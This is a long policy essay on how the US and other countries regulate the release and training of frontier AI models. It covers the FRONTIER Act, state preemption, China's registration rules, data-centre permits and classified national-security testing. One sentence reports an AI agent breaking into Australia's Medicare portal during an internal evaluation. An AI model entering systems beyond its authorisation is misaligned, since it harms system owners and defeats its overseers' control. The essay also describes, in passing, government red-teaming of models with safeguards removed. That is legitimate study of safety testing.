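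Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the limits temporary and warned against making them permanent. The order gave officials no power to require the limits. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used an export control to force Anthropic's newest models offline, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat the request as optional.

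### Ball's case that this is licensing

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, had predicted this when President Trump signed the order. In *What Should Be Done*, on his site Hyperdimensional, he argues that the voluntary programme is in fact an involuntary licensing system. His evidence is that within a month the government had withdrawn one leading model and restricted another. The essay opens with a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views.

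Ball accepted that the dangers are real but objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. An ordinary licensing law tells applicants what they have to prove. He expected that, without such a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. He doubted that the government could write a good standard soon, because it had few people with experience of frontier AI. Officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and the rest of its staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

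He also describes the harms of delay. A frontier developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell AI worldwide, rather than to a hundred customers that Washington has approved. Developers also need large numbers of real users to learn which safeguards work. And if only the government and a few large companies have the best models, people who are already powerful gain more power over everyone else.

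His prediction of constant refusals proved too strong. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the new safeguard. His complaint about the missing standard has held up better. The White House still had not published its testing framework in September, so developers seeking approval cannot tell in advance what they must do to get it.

### Rasser's review agency

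Martijn Rasser instead concludes from the same events that a statute should make the review official and specify who conducts it, how long it may take and what the government must prove. The idea had some support in the White House. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a possible security review to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs.

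Rasser writes that Congress would have to create both a trusted evaluator, which he would build around CAISI, and the legal authority to act on its findings. Without that authority, officials turn to export controls, and they need the evaluator to check claims before they act on them.

The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release, would need an outside party to validate its work, and would have to put its findings in writing. For a credible and acute threat, it could carry out an emergency review in 72 hours and issue a temporary order. It would have to give the developer a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Remedies would match the problem. If a safeguard could be bypassed in a narrow way, the agency might require a repair and closer monitoring. If a model moderately increased what criminals could do, the agency might attach conditions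 to its release.

Under these rules, the technique that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would have started a three-day review. Anthropic would have received written reasons by mid-July and might have been able to keep the model online while it repaired the safeguard.

Critics usually object that industry would capture such an agency or a president would politicise it. Rasser replies that the June order shows the existing system is already open to capture. He would protect the agency with a guaranteed budget and fixed terms for its leaders. Fixed terms are a doubtful protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because a president could probably dismiss those leaders at will. The duty to give written reasons that a court can review is a stronger protection, because it binds whoever holds the office.

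### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they had released in June and then split up by subject. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and place duties on developers in three tiers. The table below shows each tier's duties under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Developers in each tier would also have the duties of any tiers above it in the table.

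| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
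| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion in three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The computing threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. The Under Secretary may raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress can bring those models under the law.

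#### Who tests

Private bodies do most of the checking. An annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. A verifier, which is an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary, judges whether the framework is good enough. Under the bill, a framework is good enough if its safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That definition requires a verifier to weigh, for example, a model's value to thousands of hospitals against a small chance that it helps someone release a pathogen. The Under Secretary approves the verifier's methods before licensing it, can order extra assessments and can revoke the licence. But no official has to endorse the verdict on a particular developer, so in routine cases a private organisation would decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The bill also makes verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes,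 except where their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

If the verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to say what it will do about it, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether the response is adequate. The Under Secretary receives both the finding and the verifier's opinion. The bill would set fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to respond or deny access to information. It lists no penalty for a developer that responds on time but leaves the weakness in place. Fathom (2026), the group that promoted verification in California, supports the bill but wants government to have ways to make companies fix such weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

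#### Who can block a model

Only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model, and may do so on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The power covers training and internal use as well as release. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

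The Secretary can act quickly by issuing a provisional order before making a full finding. If the Secretary served one on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing. If it did so on the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to rule, and would have to prove the case for the order. The provisional order would expire on 15 April unless a final order had replaced it. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

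Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. A developer could lose six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the government had good evidence, while the whole episode over Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. But the developer would see the government's evidence at the hearing, which Anthropic said it never saw in June.

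The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent much of what happened in the summer of 2026, but officials could still get around it in two ways. They could give a different reason for the restriction, such as the diversion of technology to a foreign military, or they could ask the company to limit the model voluntarily. The bill makes improper restrictions unenforceable, but that would not prevent voluntary limits, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 without any enforcement.

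#### After the elections

The Democrats' victory in November changed the bill's prospects and its likely content. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe. On 19 November she published a summary of a new version, but not the text. The largest change is that the new version would let stricter state rules stand, whereas the original would have displaced state rules on the subjects it covers. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government.

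### Foreign and open-weight models

Release rules work best against companies with offices, staff and bank accounts in the country. The FRONTIER Act covers any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to include many foreign ones. But the Justice Department would struggle to collect $1 million a day from a laboratory in Hangzhou with no assets in the United States.

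The computing threshold may exclude such a laboratory anyway. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run as six times the number of parameters active for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model of December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pieces of text:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

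This is about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold, but V3 rivalled leading American models on many tests when it appeared. Although newer models generally use more computing power, the example shows that a threshold based on cost can miss an efficient developer.

A country can still regulate a foreign model through the businesses that bring it to users. If a foreign developer publishes an open-weight model that is very good at finding software flaws, a law could forbid cloud companies to host it until an approved body has tested it. The law could also require resellers, which sell access to other companies' models, to record where each model came from, and make deployers, which build models into their own products, responsible for using only approved versions. A bank regulator could check for the model during an ordinary inspection. Thomas's proposed register of permitted models would depend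 on duties like these. The EU takes a related approach by making many foreign developers appoint a representative inside the Union.

Italy's action against DeepSeek shows the strength and limits of this method. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores. In the same week, Microsoft and Amazon began offering the company's open-weight R1 model on their cloud services. Blocking the app had no effect on copies of the model that other companies ran. To restrict the model itself, a government would have had to regulate the companies hosting it, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose.

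Duties on hosts don't work against users who can run a model themselves. A criminal group can download the weights, run them on its own machines and ignore the register. It can also retrain the model slightly and rename it. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem by extending an emergency order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It is unclear whether that includes a cloud company with no other tie to the developer, but it clearly excludes a stranger who downloaded the weights before the order.

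Banning a dangerous model after its weights are published can take it away from banks and hospitals, which obey the law and might have used it to repair their systems, while attackers keep their copies. If the model is useful to defenders, a government may do better to let cloud companies host it for vetted customers. The case for a ban is stronger when a model offers little defensive benefit, and strongest before anyone has published the weights.

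### China's registration system

China requires official approval before many AI services reach the public. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to people in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, including most chatbots, must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

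Much of the Chinese standard is public, unlike the White House's testing framework. A technical document from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, from discrimination to content that undermines the political system. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of the questions it should answer. The provider can run these tests itself or hire a private firm. Officials then review the results and test the service themselves.

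The division of work resembles the one many American reformers want, in which private organisations measure and the government decides. The Chinese state also publishes the pass mark, including the rate of needless refusals it will tolerate. But the measures require content to reflect "core socialist values", and no independent court or free press can challenge how officials apply that phrase, so publishing the standard does not make the regulator accountable. The system is mainly meant to control what a service tells the public, so a high score is weak evidence about whether a model could break into a power station.

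The measures exempt companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without registering it under these rules. China can stop foreign services more easily than most countries can, because its regulator can have network operators block them at the border. The regulator has no comparable control over a copy of a model that someone already has on a private computer.

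### Permission to build

In the United States, the bodies that review a proposed data centre do not normally consider what its computers will be used for. A city or county decides whether the land may have an industrial building on it. A utility and the regional grid operator study whether power lines and generating plants can supply the data centre, under rules that a state commission usually writes. State or local environmental officials issue the pollution permits that its backup generators often need.

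Texas has used grid access to slow data centre construction, pausing grid approvals in August 2026. A 2025 state law, SB 6, also requires new customers that want at least 75 megawatts to pay for a study of their effect on the grid, disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state, and accept cuts to their supply in an emergency. These rules protect households from blackouts and from paying for power lines that nobody ends up using. Texas has unusual freedom to write them because most of its grid is not closely connected to other states' grids and is therefore largely exempt from federal regulation.

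A grid approval lets a data centre draw power from the public network. Withholding it does not close a data centre that is already connected, and does not necessarily stop a company from generating its own electricity. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines next to its Colossus data centre, and the county health department licensed 15 of them in July 2025. The department's job was to assess air pollution, and it had no authority over Grok, the model xAI trained there.

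#### Can a building permit control a training run?

A permit can limit how much computing happens on a site, because chips need power. It is much less useful for controlling what the chips compute. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. The time needed to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold is

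10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The site would draw roughly 140 megawatts, so the Texas rules for large customers would cover it. With 20,000 processors, the same training run would take about 145 days and draw only 28 megawatts, well below the 75-megawatt threshold. A rule designed to protect the grid would therefore miss a developer who trains a frontier model slowly on fewer processors, but cover a much larger data centre that only stores videos.

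A state could attach conditions to a permit, such as reporting large training runs. It would then need inspectors who understand AI, and the developer could train its next model in another state. A national rule that applies directly to training would be harder to avoid. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

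The FRONTIER Act would restore some of this oversight. A large frontier developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement that names its owners, offices and contacts. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the Under Secretary could not reject a complete statement. But the government would know who is training frontier models, and the Secretary would know where to send an emergency order.

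Other politicians want government to decide whether training may happen at all. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Representative Ted Lieu would interfere less with training, but would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

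The best argument for controls on training is that a model can do harm before its release. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was taking part in an internal evaluation, so a rule that applied only to public releases would not have covered it. But an official approving a training run must judge a model that does not exist yet. The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly by what a system can do, such as speed up AI research or enter secured systems without authorisation. Testers can measure those abilities only during or after training. A licence would have to rely on rough predictors such as computing power, or let a run begin and require the developer to stop for tests. The second method would catch more, but inspectors would need continuous access to a developer's most valuable secrets.

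### Nation, state and locality

The two permissions divide among the levels of American government roughly as follows.

| Level | Releasing and using models | Building data centres |
|---|---|---|
| National | Export controls; consumer protection; informal limits on releases; the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act, if it passes | Interstate power lines; federal land; imports of chips |
| State | Safety reports, incident reports and audits; tort law; rules for users; the state's own purchases | Most electricity regulation; taxes; many environmental permits |
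| Local | The locality's own purchases | Land use; building permits |

In 2026, voters used these local powers to pass more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. A county that blocks a data centre still cannot keep AI models from its residents, because developers can train the models elsewhere and offer them over the internet. Bills in Congress would make data centres pay the full cost of their power and would direct federal energy regulators to protect other customers.

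States have legislated on AI models ahead of Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The three laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, while the June federal draft would have allowed $1 million for each day of a violation.

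#### The case for preemption

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer selling the same model nationwide must satisfy every state's rules, so the strictest state can set policy for people who never voted for its legislators. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents the bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Industry counts 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption.

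The argument is strongest for decisions to block a model. If Ohio banned a model that Indiana allowed, Ohio would have to stop its residents from using it online, and the developer might withdraw the model from both states. The argument is weaker for the duties that the state laws share, because a company that has written one safety framework can publish it in both California and New York at little extra cost.

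#### The case against it

Opponents fear that Congress will remove state rules and put nothing in their place. The June draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI for three years. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected in a letter that the draft did so "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". They expected companies to use the broad clause in court against laws on child abuse material, discrimination and privacy. Their description of the draft was incomplete, because it did contain federal safety rules for the largest models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged those rules the best yet proposed at the federal level, but thought the loss of state law would outweigh them.

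The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this criticism by displacing state law in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply their general laws, so the hospital in the earlier example would keep its ordinary tort claim. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. The preemption clause does not cover land use or electricity.

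Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funding. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

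The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the FTC can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal law overrides state law under the Constitution, but an executive order or policy statement has that force only if Congress has delegated the power. Federal pressure can still succeed without legal authority. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against it. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier safety passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator in a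 primary by more than two to one.

Trahan's revised bill would set a national minimum, known as floor preemption, and leave stricter state laws in force. This would protect people in states that have passed no laws of their own, and let states go further if Congress were slow to respond to a new danger. Industry would gain little, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Courts would also have to decide which law is stricter. For example, a state might give developers 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the federal bill, but also require reports of many near misses that the bill doesn't cover. A judge would then have to decide whether to compare the two laws as a whole or clause by clause.

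## Security work that needs classified intelligence

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which frontier models the government should review. Giving an intelligence agency this job makes sense only if the tests depend on information that a private laboratory cannot get. When Britain founded the institute that is now UK AISI, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can evaluate models for national security risks, because the work requires "access to very sensitive knowledge". Some tests do require such knowledge, as do some steps within others, but private companies already do more of the work than the paper implies.

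### What the secrets are

Some of the knowledge is about what hostile states and groups are trying to do. Suppose an intelligence service learns from an intercepted message that a foreign military unit wants to disable water treatment plants and is stuck on one step of the attack. Testers who know this can check whether a frontier model would help the unit complete that step. Without the intelligence, they would have to choose among thousands of possible attacks and might test one that nobody is planning.

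To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the right answer, and weapons design is secret. American government scientists have worked on nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and they know which steps are difficult and which published descriptions are wrong.

Governments also know about software flaws that the software's makers have not found. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide together whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. A secret flaw is a good test of a model's hacking ability because it cannot have been in the model's training data. Keeping flaws secret also gives the NSA a conflict of interest, because the agency can no longer use a flaw once a model finds it for a bank's security team.

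### Classification, clearances and nuclear data

US officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its disclosure could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person must have a clearance, which officials grant after a background investigation, and must need that particular information for their work. A company also needs a facility clearance, such as Anthropic's, which officials grant after examining the company's owners, managers and premises.

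The executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. If a private laboratory discovers on its own that a model can hack into power stations, the order therefore does not cover that finding, even if it is as dangerous as a state secret.

The rule for information about nuclear weapons is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 version of the act, which is still in force, it covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and their use to produce energy. This information is secret unless the government has removed it from the category, and officials have long held that the rule applies from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine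 The Progressive from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had written without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional.

A model trained on physics papers might put a design together in much the same way. If a private tester got it to do so, the answer could be Restricted Data, and the tester might break the law by emailing it to the developer. The tester also could not find out whether the design would work without asking someone with a clearance. Because courts have not settled how the act applies to a model's output, a cautious private laboratory would not want to risk becoming the test case.

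### A classified test, step by step

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service is studying one make of hospital network equipment, and officials want to know whether a new frontier model would help the service.

Intelligence analysts first tell the test designers which equipment and type of weakness to examine. They do not reveal how they learned this, because the source is often more valuable than the information itself. The designers then build a copy of the network.

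The developer supplies the model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If the model refused to attack the network, testers would learn nothing about what it could do for someone who got around the refusal. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its latest agreements allow testing in classified environments, which generally means secure rooms and computers with no internet connection.

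Staff with clearances run the test many times and compare the results with what skilled people achieve without the model. Then they decide which details can be published. They might be able to publish that the model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, but not the name of the equipment or the log of a successful attack. The name could reveal to the foreign service that someone is reading its messages, and the log would show readers how to repeat the attack.

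Finally, officials tell the developer what it is allowed to know. They might say that the model is too good at a certain class of attack and provide harmless examples. The developer adds a safeguard without being able to examine the case that worried the officials, and the testers try again. If the model fails again, the developer may not be able to tell why.

No single agency has all the knowledge this work requires. The government created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI's predecessor chaired it, and the first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part. They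 develop tests together and try to break models' safeguards in areas from biological weapons to conventional warfare. The taskforce gives CAISI, a small civilian unit, the help of specialists it could not afford to hire.

CAISI's place among the security agencies is uncertain. In June 2026, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing its assessments, according to the Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The section on AI threats in a White House national security memorandum mentioned security officials but not CAISI. Analysts expected the security agencies to share less with the public and other researchers than CAISI had.

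Britain's example shows that an institute can do secret work and still publish research. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that UK AISI recruits from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that it publishes research while helping the security agencies prepare for new threats. According to the AI Security Institute, its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence laboratory. It can evidently decide what is safe to publish despite these ties, so CAISI's silence reflects a policy choice.

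### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented case of secret knowledge reaching a private developer involves the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons. In April 2024, its staff began trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

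After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about building a weapon from one about energy, medicine or policy. Officials kept the list's secrecy level low enough to share it with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or benign, as its *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes.

The NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic wrote more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct overall.

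These percentages also reveal the make-up of the test. If *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful, all the errors came from the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so

1 − 0.052 × *h* = 0.962, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73.

Roughly 80 of the 300 prompts were therefore benign. The classifier flagged none of them, which is encouraging, but as a rule of thumb, when no errors occur in *n* trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, which here is nearly 4 per cent. Even a much lower rate matters, because harmful conversations are rare. Suppose 10,000 people ask Claude about nuclear topics and 10 of them want a weapon. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the classifier would flag about 100 innocent people along with nine or ten dangerous ones.

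Something like this happened when Anthropic used the classifier on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations by mistake. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, labelled them harmless. The classifier also flagged conversations by Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The only evidence that it works on real conversations comes from Anthropic, which has not published figures for them.

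The case narrows the British claim. Government scientists had to do the first round of testing, write the list and check the answers, but a private company could build the safeguard, run it and fix its mistakes without learning how to make a bomb. Anthropic offered the approach to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way.

### Why a private standards body would struggle

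Private employees can work with a state's most sensitive secrets. Contractors, including a Honeywell subsidiary, run the three laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. But the government owns the laboratories, clears their staff and can replace the contractors. An industry-funded standards body would start without these government controls.

Staffing would be the first difficulty. Thomas points out that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances that sensitive cyber and biological tests require. The government occasionally gives foreigners limited access to classified information, but not to Top Secret material or Restricted Data. Many of the researchers who could test a frontier model are foreign nationals, so the body would have to keep some of its staff out of the classified tests. Its supervising agency would need clearances too. Under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reported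 plan, an AI regulator modelled on FINRA would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which, Thomas notes, lacks the clearance system to evaluate cyber or biological threats.

The body would also attract spies. A thief who broke into the evaluator might reach unreleased models from every developer, not just one. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, expect it to become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Vinh Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and Elham Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at NIST. The three add that an AI evaluator would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done. If the evaluator works under a government contract, officials could classify such a finding, and the evaluator might be unable to tell the developer. If it works independently,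 the finding may have no legal protection beyond ordinary trade secrecy.

Clearances would also weaken the body's independence. Thomas would protect his SRO from partisan pressure by letting only its own board remove board members. But if their work required clearances, the executive branch could cut the body off from classified tests by revoking those clearances. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that clearance decisions belong largely to the executive. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a private security firm that employed Chris Krebs. As head of CISA, Krebs had contradicted the president's claims about fraud in the 2020 election.

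### A small cleared group and three tiers

Nguyen and colleagues want the link with the intelligence agencies to be designed before the first secret finding appears. A small group with clearances inside the intelligence community would use what the government knows about threats to improve the tests. Outside institutions, not the cleared group, would write the tests and run the evaluations. RAND, which has long experience of classified research, might do this alongside a civil rights group.

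The results would come in three tiers. The table applies them to the flaw-finding model, with illustrative contents.

| Tier | Who would see it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified rating | Everyone | "High" for cyberattack ability, and the test's date |
| Lab-confidential finding | The developer and the evaluator | The requests that got around a safeguard |
| Classified capability details | People with clearances | How the model broke into equipment that a foreign service is studying |

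The middle tier is especially useful because it prevents officials from classifying a finding just to keep it from the public. Much of the information a developer needs to repair a model is dangerous to publish but contains nothing from intelligence sources.

The plan depends heavily on who assigns a finding to a tier. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national security designations expand when nobody has defined them. Written definitions will not stop that if only the officials who apply them can see the findings. Someone other than those officials, such as a cleared inspector or the staff of a congressional committee, would need the power to move a finding down a tier.

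The cleared group could also influence the tests more than the plan suggests. If it mentions only attacks by China, the outsiders will test for those and have no way of knowing what it left out. Nguyen and colleagues also want to reserve seats for allied governments, whose representatives could see American classified details only if Washington agreed to share them.

### What companies know and governments do not

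Threat intelligence, information about who is attacking whom and how, often starts with private companies. In December 2020 the security firm FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to a tampered update from SolarWinds, a maker of network software. Russian spies had used the same update to get into several US government departments, and the government had not noticed for months.

Frontier developers have a similar advantage, because people who misuse a closed model leave a record on the developer's servers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, after its own investigation, that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. American agencies generally need legal authority to search such records, so they depend on what developers volunteer. The October practices for control incidents recommend notifying the government,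 according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Companies can also hold information as sensitive as anything a government holds. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

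The agencies did not describe the discoveries, and an official would not name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Days earlier, Anthropic had published a finding of its own after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. One of its models had found a possible way to attack lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the newer standards. The official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery.

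Because Anthropic published its claim, other cryptographers could check it, and some criticised the company for causing alarm. Nobody outside the agencies can check the secret discoveries, so a bank has to rely on the agencies' word when deciding how urgently to replace its encryption. Secrecy may still be right if describing the discoveries would help attackers before banks can upgrade. The agencies can judge this better than any one company because they know which systems use the affected encryption and who is collecting messages.

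Companies need some legal protection to share what they find, because a report to the government might expose a developer to lawsuits and discussions among rivals might break competition law. Only a legislature can remove those risks. Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit group, noted in a court filing that GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse, depended on statutory protections due to expire on 30 September 2026.

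Governments also publish some of what they learn. In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued an unclassified advisory about Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones (NSA, 2026). A developer can use such a warning to look for this activity in its own records, even if no one on its staff has a security clearance.

### The case against secret criteria

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticises the American system's rules more than its use of classified intelligence. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay secret. She objects that a developer cannot predict whether its model will be covered, does not know what happens when the review period runs out, and has nowhere to appeal. She also writes that officials have not published how they chose the roughly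 100 organisations with early access to restricted models.

Secrecy also favours companies that already know the officials. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview of the testing framework that the White House finished in August. A small developer might therefore fail a test that a larger rival could prepare for.

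Protect Democracy sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

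Governments tend to classify more than they need to. Officials risk punishment for revealing a secret but almost none for keeping too many. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that leaving AI safety to secret executive decisions pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, which rarely require secrecy.

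#### Public thresholds and secret methods

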